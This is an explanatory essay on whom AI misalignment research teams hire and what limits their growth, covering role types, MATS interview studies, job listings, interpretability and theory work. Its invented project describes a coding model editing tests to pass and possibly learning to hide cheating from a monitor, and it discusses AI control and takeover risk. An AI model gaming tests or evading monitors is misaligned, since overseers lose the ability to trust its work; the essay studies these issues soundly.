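# Whom AI misalignment research teams want to hire, and what limits their growth

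## What misalignment teams do and whom they employ

AI misalignment research is the part of AI safety that studies systems pursuing goals or behaving in ways their developers did not intend. Researchers worry mainly about future systems capable enough for such behaviour to cause a catastrophe, but they experiment on current models. The field began very small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute dates from 2000 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005, and *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists each with about ten technical staff. Large AI companies, non-profits, government institutes and universities now have misalignment teams.

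People in the field disagree about what keeps misalignment teams from growing faster. Some say the teams lack engineers, while others say they lack theorists, experienced supervisors, or staff of any kind. The answer depends on who counts as a misalignment researcher, which depends on what "misalignment" covers.

### Misalignment and its neighbours

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides severe harms from AI into four areas. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that matches very skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Misuse is harm that a user asks for against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets a model's help in attacking a power station. Misalignment is harm that the system knowingly causes against the developer's intent, as when it gives an answer that survives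 human checking although it has the information that the answer is wrong. A mistake is harm that the system causes unknowingly, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly in that definition. They include a system with a bias that training made instinctive, and a system that makes no attempt to hide what it does. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values, with no requirement that the system act knowingly.

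The four areas matter for hiring because each calls for different remedies. Ordinary safety engineering, especially testing, deals with most mistakes. Misuse calls for security staff, access restrictions and filters. Misalignment calls for people who can work out how to supervise and train a system that may be better at the task than its supervisors. Success in one area also does not carry over to the next. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that an aligned system creates its own risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk.

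"Loss of control" is a related term that often appears in the same job advertisements and policy papers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to mean that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, misalignment makes loss of control more likely, though experts disagree widely about how likely it is. The two ideas are still separate, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

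Bias and content safety are harder to separate from misalignment. Bias is the unfair treatment of a group, as when a hiring filter marks down women's applications. Content safety means keeping abusive, sexual or dangerous material out of a product's output. The hiring filter's developers presumably did not intend its bias, so on the loosest definition the filter is misaligned too. In practice, researchers divide the work by subject and by community. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorts papers into a safety set and an ethics set by keyword, and the safety keywords include goal misalignment, power-seeking, the shutdown problem and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success). This division is a convention, but a reasonable one. Auditing a hiring filter for fairness takes different training from testing whether a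 model deceives its overseers, and the people who do this work rarely compete for the same jobs.

Company department names do not follow the convention. In August 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reportedly formed a top-level department for AI data and safety. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the department finds, generates, cleans and grades training data. A count of safety staff based on department names would include everyone who works there.

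### One small project, and who does what

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its alignment team's work under two headings. The first is training methods that make a model helpful, harmless and honest. The second is evaluation and oversight, which means testing whether the model stays that way and managing the risk when it does not. Misalignment research also includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, and theory, the study of what conclusions the experiments could support.

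An invented project shows how they fit together. A company trains a model to write code and rewards it whenever the program passes a set of tests. Sometimes the model edits the tests instead of fixing the program. The company could add a monitor, a second model that reads the first one's work and flags cheating, and penalize the first model for every flag. Shah and colleagues warn that such a penalty could lead the model to hide the bad behaviour rather than drop it. The project tests whether this happens.

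The research lead picks this question over a dozen others and decides what result would change the company's practice. A research scientist turns it into an experiment with two training runs, one in which the monitor only records its flags and one in which each flag reduces the model's reward. The scientist also specifies a hidden check that isn't used in training, such as comparing the test files before and after. The conclusion depends on this check. Suppose that without the penalty, the monitor flags 20 attempts in 100 and the hidden check finds cheating in 22. With the penalty, the flags fall to 2. If the hidden check now finds 3, the penalty has mostly worked. If it finds 18, the model has learned to get past the monitor, and the company is worse off than before because the monitor now misses most of the cheating.

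A research engineer builds the sealed environment in which the model writes code, connects the monitor, keeps the training job running across many processors, and notices when a surprising result comes from a logging error. An interpretability researcher then searches the model's internal activity for a signal that accompanies cheating, and checks whether it also appears in attempts the monitor did not flag. If the finding holds up, evaluation staff turn the hidden check into a standard test for every new model.

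Alignment theorists ask whether a result from a small coding environment is any evidence of how a far more capable system would behave over months of unobserved work. This is the central problem for Sequent, an organisation working on alignment theory outside the big companies. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Sequent wants principled reasons to believe that alignment observed in situations researchers control will carry over to situations they cannot easily control, and it considers most of the leading companies' work "essentially reactive".

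Meanwhile, a research manager asks each person every week what is holding up their work. The manager gets the project its share of computing time and talks the scientist out of a fourth side experiment. The manager does not need to have chosen the research question and may have no strong view about it.

### Job titles

In that project, the research engineer builds and runs the software and experiments needed to answer a question, the research scientist designs and interprets the experiments, the research lead sets the direction, and the research manager supports people's planning, progress and working relations. The last two roles are easy to confuse, and small organisations often give both to one person, but they require different talents. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of roughly three years of published material on hiring in the field, says that a great research manager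 does not have to be a great researcher.

Laboratories do not sharply distinguish engineers from scientists, some of them on principle. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, an older listing circulating by April 2024, says that the company has no boundaries between engineering and research and expects all technical staff to contribute to both. Anthropic combines the two jobs in the title of another listing, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, and looks for applicants who could describe themselves as "both a scientist and an engineer".

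Google DeepMind has not always advertised for scientists and engineers under separate titles. In February 2025 its AGI Safety and Alignment team advertised separately for research scientists and research engineers, and invited strong software engineers with some machine-learning background to apply for the engineering posts. A later Google DeepMind post describes the role as "member of technical staff", with some people leaning more towards engineering and others towards science. Formal listings still use the old title. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), posted in July, requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research, and experience of working with research teams. A doctorate is not among the minimum requirements.

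The titles also don't show whether someone works on safety research or implementation, a division that matters more to the people doing the jobs. John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, found that the leading AI companies separate the two. Researchers try out new ideas. Implementation staff build them into the company's products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies fill implementation jobs largely from their existing engineers, who already know the systems, and outsiders have little chance to learn the work elsewhere. Headcounts of safety staff include both groups, but newcomers can realistically apply only for the research jobs.

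A claim that the field "needs researchers" can mean several things. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that many posts about hiring never define "research", which may even include legal and policy work.

### Experimentalists, conceptual researchers and amplifiers

Job titles are a poor guide, so MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, sorts people by what they are good at. Many later arguments about hiring use its terms. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams (a forum name), Jones and colleagues, describes three types of people, based on 31 interviews with senior figures in the field.

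An "Iterator" is an experimentalist who is good at running many informative experiments quickly. Experienced Iterators predict how an experiment will come out, act on the result without stopping to formalise it, and know what they will run next as soon as processors are free. In the coding project, an Iterator would see the first result at noon and have five variants running by evening. The study's main example is Ethan Perez, and its others are Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks.

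A "Connector" is a conceptual researcher who frames problems, starts new agendas and links theory to experiment. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner are examples. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, so they are not pure theorists. They differ from other experimenters in choosing experiments based on a worked-out picture of the problem. A Connector might have started the coding project from a general suspicion that punishing visible cheating selects for hidden cheating.

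"Amplifier" is harder to translate. It covers people who have enough technical background to be useful as researchers, but whose main value lies in managing people or projects, or in communicating. The research manager above is typical, and yams and colleagues also put most staff at training and community-building organisations, including their own, in this category.

These types cut across job titles. A research engineer may be an experimentalist, and a research lead may be an experimentalist or a conceptual researcher. The study presents the types as a rough way to group a messy set of skills and acknowledges that experienced researchers often fit no single type. One organisation developed the scheme from anonymous interviews, partly to guide its own admissions. After the later interviews, Teichman's impression was that the types still applied but the emphasis among them was shifting. Employers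 in 2024 mostly wanted experimentalists.

### Employers and numbers

Whom a team employs depends on the kind of employer. AI companies have the largest models and huge shared codebases, which yams and colleagues say risk overwhelming many developers. Most small non-profits develop around one conceptual researcher's idea and hire others to pursue it, which leaves little room for a second founder-like figure. University groups care more about connecting today's models to the older literature on artificial intelligence. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test the companies' models from outside. Some researchers also work independently on grants.

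All of these teams are small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that there were 620 full-time technical staff worldwide in 2025. It lists ten at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university centre, and three at the non-profit Truthful AI. Its figures for the companies are surprisingly low, at 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI.

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a March 2026 column, reports a larger number from a much broader count. After OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to supply figures, Olson asked the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai to count their safety staff. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to the column's full text in Mint, it identified 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%.

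Both parts of that fraction are uncertain. Glass.ai counted people who align models with human values, keep products secure, or try to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis. It also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug-bounty schemes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Only some of the 373 can be working on misalignment. But searching public profiles also misses people, and three of the companies said the estimates were too low. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. None of the three offered a better number, and xAI did not reply. The number of misalignment staff could therefore be higher or lower than 373, but the count suggests that the four companies employ hundreds at most, unless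 the search missed a great many people.

The newest sizeable employer is ByteDance. In October 2026 its AI laboratory, Seed, announced an Alignment & Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers for Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Seed promised the team computing power comparable to what its frontier-model teams get, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Seed is also moving its existing Responsible AI team and some of its chat-model staff into the new team. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) names Yan Lin as the head. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, Chinese laboratories had mostly left such work to company-wide compliance departments, and Seed is the first leading one to create a separate department for it. The remit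 again mixes categories, since keeping AI agents within their authorised limits is misalignment work, while guarding against help with chemical or biological weapons is mostly about misuse. ByteDance Seed's careers page asks for "10 top researchers worldwide", a phrase that doesn't indicate what type of researcher it wants.

Ten posts is a lot in a field of this size, but whether filling them speeds up the research depends on what the team is short of. A binding constraint is the input that currently limits output, and adding other inputs achieves little. If a team has two supervisors who can each guide three newcomers well, a seventh newcomer adds almost nothing, however talented, while a third supervisor makes room for three more. Once the team has enough supervisors, something else becomes the binding constraint, perhaps money or computing power, so two teams can have different constraints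 in the same year.

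## The case for engineers, experimentalists and interpretability researchers

In his 2021 post *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote that the company could always use more researchers and operations staff, but that a shortage of great engineers was limiting its safety work. Several other safety organisations had told him they felt the same. If someone thought they could write a substantial pull request for a major machine-learning library (a proposed code change that the project's maintainers review before accepting), Jones wrote, the main AI safety labs wanted to interview them that day.

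### Why experiments created a demand for engineers

Before 2020, safety researchers could mostly only predict what might go wrong with advanced AI. In May 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that did surprisingly well on a wide range of tasks. Jones thought it plausible that GPT-3 already had some of the faults that would make later systems dangerous, and that fixing them in GPT-3 would help to fix them later. If he was right, researchers could now run experiments. But Jones estimated that each project on a real language model would need hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom code, and few people in AI safety had learned to handle that much.

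Jones argued that engineers were needed for more than cleaning up researchers' rough prototypes, because building the prototype had itself become an engineering problem. His evidence is anecdotal. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were both engineers. At Anthropic, some of the purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves and testing variants of a model's design, while one of the purest researchers spent a week rewriting the protocol that programs on different machines use to call one another. Jones also thought the field was losing applicants because good engineers assumed that engineering meant tidying up after researchers. They applied for research posts instead and did badly because interviewers judged them on their weaker skills.

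Anthropic firmly required only that its engineers be great at software and easy to get on with. Experience with distributed systems (programs that run across many machines), numerical computing or machine-learning papers was welcome, but several of its engineers had only one of these or none. In a recruiting message to a mailing list for women in machine learning, Jones (2021) said that writing pull requests for the major libraries was "what all our research reduces to". When he met possible applicants in person, he also asked for their thoughts on AI and the future, and hoped for a nuanced answer.

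In comments under the post, Jones gave three reasons why these jobs were so hard to fill. Too few people had heard of the work. Applicants tended to lack numerical and distributed-systems experience more than machine learning, and he thought someone with university mathematics could learn machine learning in a few months. And Anthropic was looking for "very, very good software engineers". The last reason complicates his argument, because a company that hires only exceptional engineers will report a shortage however many competent ones apply.

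Jones was also recruiting for his own employer. A year later, Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) accepted his claim and extended it to web developers, product managers, designers and founders. Ought, a non-profit, was then building a research assistant called Elicit and also needed the people it said the field lacked. Jones and Ought may both have been right about their own teams, but learning about the field as a whole required asking many employers the same question.

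### What employers told MATS in early 2024

MATS did so in the winter and spring of 2024, in the 31 interviews that also produced its scheme of Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers. The interviews lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. MATS spoke to senior researchers and heads of organisations, and also to funders, strategists and policy experts, all of whom stayed anonymous. yams and colleagues published a distilled consensus rather than individual answers, so outsiders cannot tell how many people held each view. They ranked the needs of four kinds of employer:

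| Kind of organisation | Whom it most wanted, in order |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Experimentalists, then amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 full-time staff | Experimentalists, then machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 full-time staff | Amplifiers, then experimentalists |
| Independent research | Experimentalists, then conceptual researchers |

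The companies' safety teams had a large backlog of experiments they already wanted to run and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. In the invented project about a coding model that cheats on its tests, for example, comparing five kinds of penalty at three strengths on four models already takes 60 training runs, and each surprising result leads to more. A competent programmer can work through a list of planned runs, but turning a vague question into a run takes someone who has done it before. The companies therefore most wanted experienced experimentalists with a strong machine-learning background.

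They also set a very high bar for software skill in almost every role. A newcomer to one of these companies has to find where to make a change in an enormous codebase, most of it written in-house, and make it without breaking anyone else's work. The companies also wanted strong developers because good code is easier to extend, which saves time for everyone who later builds on it.

Small organisations wanted experimentalists with at least some experience, and universities mostly wanted experimentalists too. Funders of independent researchers said they already had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals within a few established directions. From this, yams and colleagues inferred that funders also preferred an experimentalist's approach. Few employers of any kind wanted conceptual researchers. Once organisations reached around 20 staff, they began to need people who could manage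 projects and other people.

Experimentalists are also less risky to hire. Nearly all have already proved themselves elsewhere, often as highly productive engineers, and they can do useful work while still learning. Those from outside the field may still need six months or more of retraining. MATS decided to give experimentalists more weight in its admissions, partly because it found them easier to identify, train and place.

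Employers wanted many experimentalists, but the discussion under the study gives some reason to doubt that a shortage of them was the main constraint on growth. According to yams, employers commonly wanted about 50 more experimentalists, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two conceptual researchers. Each research agenda, yams thought, could probably have absorbed more than 100 experimentalists if it had had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, money. On that account, the shortage of managers was the main constraint, even where a team would list five times as many vacancies for experimentalists.

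In the same discussion, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team also said that the team considered managers its most important hire at the time and expected its growth to depend on finding them. But the same person thought the study undersold research engineers. The team had just published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which identified millions of readable features inside one of Anthropic's commercial models, and it could not have done that work without engineers solving very hard infrastructure problems. yams replied that this didn't conflict with the study's findings. One manager makes room for five to ten more experimentalists, so comparing the two roles one for one makes little sense.

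MATS began the interviews to check a common claim that the field mainly lacked research leaders. It found the claim partly true, mostly for mid-sized organisations, but even those employers often cared more about a leader's people skills than about original ideas.

The choice of interviewees also favours experimentalists somewhat. yams and colleagues restricted the study to research on current and foreseeable AI techniques, and included theory mainly where it had a strong basis in experiments. They said they did this because employers offered few jobs for anything else. That was reasonable for a programme trying to place its graduates, but it meant surveying employers who run experiments and so naturally want to hire experimentalists.

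The study records demand in early 2024, and its interviewees disagreed about what they would need later. Teichman's interviews for MATS in late 2025 again found a strong preference for people who can quickly run experiments on established agendas. Demand had therefore lasted nearly two years, although most of the technical organisations expected it to weaken as AI systems took over more of the routine work.

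### What the advertisements ask for

Recent job advertisements are largely consistent with the interviews. An advertisement is a firmer commitment than an interview answer, because an employer can tell an interviewer it wants 50 new people without having the money to pay them.

In a January 2026 listing for an alignment job, Anthropic asked for some familiarity with technical safety research, a preference for fast group projects over long solo ones, and a willingness to pick up work outside the job description. Published papers were helpful but optional, as was experience with language models, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding some of its actions), or complex shared codebases and the software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. Anthropic said applicants did not need formal credentials or every listed skill, though it gave a bachelor's degree as the baseline.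 The salary was $315,000 to $340,000 a year, before equity.

By the end of June the pay had gone up a little. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) offered $350,000 in San Francisco to people who wanted to build and run "elegant and thorough machine learning experiments". The job board that carried the listing had 89 disclosed salaries for AI research engineers of all kinds, ranging from about $126,000 to $500,000. The median was $300,000, so Anthropic's offer was about a sixth higher. It would have to pay something like that, since most people who could do the job could also work on making models more capable.

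In its July 2026 listing, described earlier, Google DeepMind asks for much the same person. It specifies years of experience, while Anthropic names the kinds of systems an applicant might have worked on. Both companies ask for some education, though not necessarily a doctorate, and for evidence that the applicant has built things.

Another Anthropic listing from January 2026 offered more, $340,000 to $425,000, for a post that called for some familiarity with interpretability. The company hoped for someone who had both scaled up engineering infrastructure and worked on "open-ended, exploratory research agendas aimed at foundational insights". Few people have done both, because infrastructure work rewards reliability and planning while exploratory research involves a lot of abandoned code. That scarcity may partly explain the high pay.

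These salaries come from one very rich company and are little guide to what a small non-profit can offer. Most of the smallest organisations in the 2024 study were short of money, so the salary itself could well have been what limited their growth.

### Research jobs and production jobs

Even a strong engineer can apply for only some of the safety work at AI companies. The companies mostly give the rest, the implementation (or production) work described earlier, to existing employees.

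Suppose a research team finds a training method that cuts a model's seriously harmful answers from 20 in 10,000 to 5. The researchers have shown that the method can work, and they can publish the result. A production engineer then tries it on the company's next release and finds that the model now refuses ordinary chemistry homework and writes slightly worse code. The engineer has to find a version that keeps most of the benefit without these problems or damage to anything else customers want from the model, and fit it into a training process that many other teams are changing at the same time.

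Teichman's interviewees told MATS that this work requires knowledge of the company's own systems and senior software skills, which usually take years in industry to develop. Since nobody can practise the work outside the companies, outsiders can't get the experience they need to be hired.

Fellowship graduates have better prospects in research roles, particularly if they have a speciality such as evaluating language models. Even in research roles, the interviewees said, most newcomers struggle to judge how long a piece of code has to last, and therefore how much care it needs. A script for one afternoon's experiment needs much less than a tool that colleagues will use for years. Newcomers also struggle to find their way around a large codebase and to coordinate with other teams.

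One suggestion was that fellowships give participants a shared computing cluster and a large model codebase, and have them contribute through pull requests. This would turn the pull request, which Jones had used to test whether someone was ready to apply, into a way to train them. No fellowship could copy a company's whole product, so the idea would probably help applicants to research teams more than people hoping to go straight into production work. A company short of production engineers can get them fastest by moving some of its own engineers from other projects.

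### Interpretability as a profile of its own

Interpretability researchers are mostly experimentalists too, but they need different mathematics and start projects with much less of a plan. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has written a lot of advice for people who want to join the field. "Mechanistic" means that researchers look at a model's internal numbers as well as its inputs and outputs.

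Nanda and Smith's guide to the basic skills begins with linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, which they want readers to understand intuitively. Linear algebra matters because a language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and much of the research consists of finding out what a particular direction among those vectors stands for.

In one beginner's exercise, for example, a researcher feeds 32 cheerful prompts and 32 sad ones to a small model and records the vector h that each produces at a middle layer. Subtracting the average vector for the sad prompts from the average for the cheerful ones gives v, a guess at the direction that represents cheerfulness. The researcher then uses a technique called steering, which replaces h with h + cv at that layer while the model writes new text, where c sets the strength of the push. A second model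 rates how happy the results sound. If the ratings rise as c grows, the direction has something to do with mood.

A linear probe uses the same vectors to detect something instead of changing it. The researcher fits a list of weights w and a constant k so that the score w·h + k is positive when, for example, a coding model is cheating and negative when it is not. Neither technique needs anything beyond a first university course. Nanda also recommends a basic grasp of probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus, and generally tells beginners not to bother with other mathematics. They do need to be quick and confident with the mathematics they use every day.

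In the invented coding project, the scientist fixed the comparison and the hidden check before training began, but an interpretability researcher often starts with only a model that does something odd. Working out what is going on, and what question to ask about it, can take more than half of a project. Nanda tells newcomers to aim for a new plot every few minutes when experiments are quick, and to try a different approach after two hours without learning anything. He advises them to spend at most a month on the basics, then several weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Only then should they try longer projects, working in sprints of a week or two and dropping each project at the end of its sprint unless it looks promising.

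Nanda includes this kind of work in his own selection process. He asked applicants who wanted him as a mentor to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in interpretability and show what progress they made, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. He admitted 30 people to a month of remote training and took ten of them on to the main programme.

Exploring this freely produces plenty of wrong answers, so researchers also need the habit of trying to disprove their own explanations. Nanda's rule of thumb is that an exciting result is more likely to be false than a dull one. Suppose that a probe in the coding project correctly labels 95% of the attempts as cheating or honest. It may be detecting the model's intention to cheat. But a model that cheats by editing the tests will also mention the test files more often, and the probe may be detecting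 those mentions instead. To find out, the researcher collects honest attempts in which the model had a legitimate reason to discuss the test files. If the probe flags 80 in 100 of these, it was detecting talk about tests. If it flags 4, the first explanation has survived one attempt to refute it. The researcher should then compare the probe with something simpler, such as a second model that just reads the transcript, because the team learns very little from a probe that does no better.

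People come to this work from many backgrounds. Anthropic describes AI research in its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* listing as an empirical science that has as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science. Nanda has no doctorate, and applicants to such mentoring programmes range from undergraduates to a few professors. Nanda warns scientists from other fields that they will have to relearn some of their instincts.

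Jones's argument applies here too. Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons Nanda's team turns down otherwise promising researchers. Someone at a university or working alone can do good interpretability research on small models with short pieces of code, but at a company they would share a large codebase with hundreds of others. By April 2024, Anthropic was telling prospective interpretability engineers that few things could speed up the research more than great infrastructure. The job included making the computing cluster more reliable for big runs, improving the team's tools, and designing and running experiments.

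### Whether the practical turn changed who gets hired

Interpretability researchers long hoped to reverse-engineer a model completely, as a programmer might recover a program's logic from its compiled code. Nanda's team has dropped that as its main goal. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of November 2025, the team explained that it now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. It measures its progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models and which stand in for what they will eventually need. The team starts with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and designs a new method only if these fail.

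*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports the change with an example from Anthropic. When researchers there studied how a Claude model recognises that someone is testing it, simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Nanda told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

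If other teams follow, the ideal recruit will change somewhat. A team that wants to know whether a probe beats a simpler method needs someone who can choose an informative task, set up a fair comparison and accept the result if the simpler method wins. It has less need for a specialist in complex techniques for reverse-engineering networks. Interpretability teams would then want someone closer to the general experimentalist whom the rest of the field wants. Google DeepMind's team says its new scope includes much work outside mechanistic interpretability. It still runs exploratory projects, but recommends giving them a time limit and ending them with a proxy task to check whether the researcher has found anything real.

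Anthropic's advertisements changed later and less. In January 2026, Anthropic still described the interpretability team's purpose as reverse-engineering trained models in its listings for *Research Engineer, Interpretability* and *Research Scientist, Interpretability*. By August, Anthropic said in a listing for an infrastructure job that the team works to understand what happens inside models and "applies our best techniques to keep frontier AI safe". The comparison with reverse-engineering a computer program still appeared further down in that listing. Recruiters often reuse old text, so the wording is weak evidence about whom the team hires.

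In 2024 Anthropic wanted interpretability engineers who could make large computing jobs run reliably. Two years later it also wanted an early member of a new infrastructure group, who would give researchers easy access to the internals of its most advanced models while keeping that access private and protecting the models from leaks and misuse. The practical turn has not reduced the demand for engineers, and at Anthropic the engineering seems to have become more specialised.

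A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to this turn, arguing in deliberately provocative terms that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, and they would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might prove useful within ten years. On this view, a team that selects for practical results will turn away the people most likely to find something fundamental. The historical point is reasonable, but it doesn't help a hiring manager identify which curious applicants will make such discoveries. Unlike Darwin, a team that expects dangerous AI systems within a few years also has a reason to want useful results soon.

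### Do too many newcomers choose interpretability?

A different worry is that interpretability already attracts more than its share of newcomers. The best-documented case is the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort of 63 fellows. Rocket and colleagues found that 52% of the fellows' final presentations featured interpretability research, and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability specifically. Counted by research agenda, 44% of the cohort worked on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations of risky behaviour, 17% on oversight and control of AI systems, and much smaller shares on more theoretical subjects.

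MATS thought it had taken on too many mechanistic interpretability projects. It had about 60 fellows in a field it estimated at about 500 technical researchers, so an unbalanced cohort could skew the whole field. It planned to take on fewer such projects next time and more on evaluations, oversight and control.

These figures reflect MATS's choice of mentors as well as newcomers' preferences. MATS picks its mentors first and then admits fellows to suit them, and Nanda alone had ten of the 63. If MATS had chosen different mentors, the same applicants might have produced a very different cohort. The figures also cover only one cohort, from more than two years ago.

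Still, the objection has a sound economic basis. A reader of the 2024 study suggested that if 100 people were already working on interpretability, they would be taking most of the easy problems, and each further experimentalist would add less. In reply, yams cited the backlog of experiments and said this effect would become noticeable only at a few orders of magnitude more than 100 people. That is many times more than the entire field employs, so yams probably just meant that saturation was nowhere near. But yams agreed that more of the same brings diminishing returns, and thought that five experimentalists, one manager and one conceptual researcher would achieve more in interpretability than 30 experimentalists on their own, though nobody has measured this.

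Nanda thinks most machine-learning researchers still neglect interpretability, but also that newcomers keep crowding into whichever technique was fashionable a year earlier. In September 2025 his main example was the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that breaks a model's internal activity into more readable parts. Many papers had already made slight improvements to it, and he thought another would add little. Within AI safety, he considered interpretability less neglected than scalable oversight (supervising systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors) and AI control (limiting the damage a misaligned system could do).

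Interpretability is unusually easy to start alone. There are good free tutorials, small models run on cheap hardware, and an experiment can produce results in minutes. This makes it a good place to learn, but it also means that many applicants arrive with similar projects. Few of them will have worked on a large shared codebase, because that is hard to do at home. A company team can therefore receive many applications and still struggle to fill a post, which suggests that the crowding is mostly among beginners with the same few skills.

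That makes it hard for a newcomer today to repeat Nanda's career. He told 80,000 Hours he was lucky to enter interpretability when it was exciting but still tiny, because people in a small, fast-growing field can very quickly become some of its most experienced members. Someone hoping for the same luck would probably do better to choose a subject that is still small.

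## The case for theorists and conceptual researchers

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks his field mostly studies what is easy to study. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares it to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. People who share this view see experiments on today's models as the easy place to look. Researchers can run them quickly and learn something each time, but the main danger may come from systems far more capable than their supervisors, which nobody can test yet. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would become a mature science with agreed problems and methods, and then speed up, but he now calls that hope "basically dead".

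If he is right, another 50 experimentalists would produce many results but little progress. The field would be short of people who can state the main problem precisely enough for others to work on it, or who can find a new way to attack it. Some are theorists, who work mainly with definitions and proofs, and others are conceptual researchers of the kind MATS calls Connectors.

### Why present methods might all fail together

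Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, has returned to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley that works mostly on theory. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) guessed there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

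In the invented coding project, a hidden check could show whether the penalty had made the model honest or just better at hiding. Christiano expects such checks to stop working at some point, when people can't recognise harmful behaviour even after someone points it out.

Christiano sorts most current research into adjusting training so that models turn out better, building monitors and controls so that a takeover attempt would fail, and detecting misalignment. Within the first two groups, the methods tend to succeed or fail together. If very capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up, every way of adjusting the training fails. Better detection would reveal the problem but not fix it. Existing work would then only buy time, probably months or years rather than decades, and somebody would have to find another approach in the middle of a crisis. Christiano would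 like a few people to start looking for one now.

ARC's own approach rests on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computer program's behaviour has an explanation. Mathematicians and physicists can nearly always explain a surprising result from a simulation of billiard balls eventually, but nobody can do this for a large AI model. The only way to predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve a certain kind of maths problem is to run it and count. The second bet is that a computer search could find such explanations for neural networks, much as training finds the networks themselves. Researchers could then predict when a model will start to behave differently.

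Christiano thinks the first bet will very likely pay off and gives the second less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and suggests that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. In the comments on the post, he acknowledged that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

He also wrote that the safety community is "undervaluing this type of work", in a post that invited readers to apply for jobs. But he thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, with a bit of effort on the most promising new methods, so his argument supports adding only a few more theorists to a field that has very few.

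The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was once the best-known home for such people. It promoted agent foundations, the attempt to define exactly what goals, beliefs and reasoning are in any capable agent. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a typical result from 2014, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, Christiano and four others. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because a theorem of logic guarantees that each finds the proof it needs, although they seem bound to wait for each other forever.

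MIRI has since moved away from technical research. A commenter under *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that MIRI had "essentially declared defeat", and that many people concluded any similar approach was doomed. This is only one person's impression of how others reacted, but if it is right, theorists lost an employer and their subject lost some of its reputation. The same commenter still considered the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious approach, and MIRI's retreat is better evidence that the problem is hard than that it is unimportant.

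### What theory teams look for

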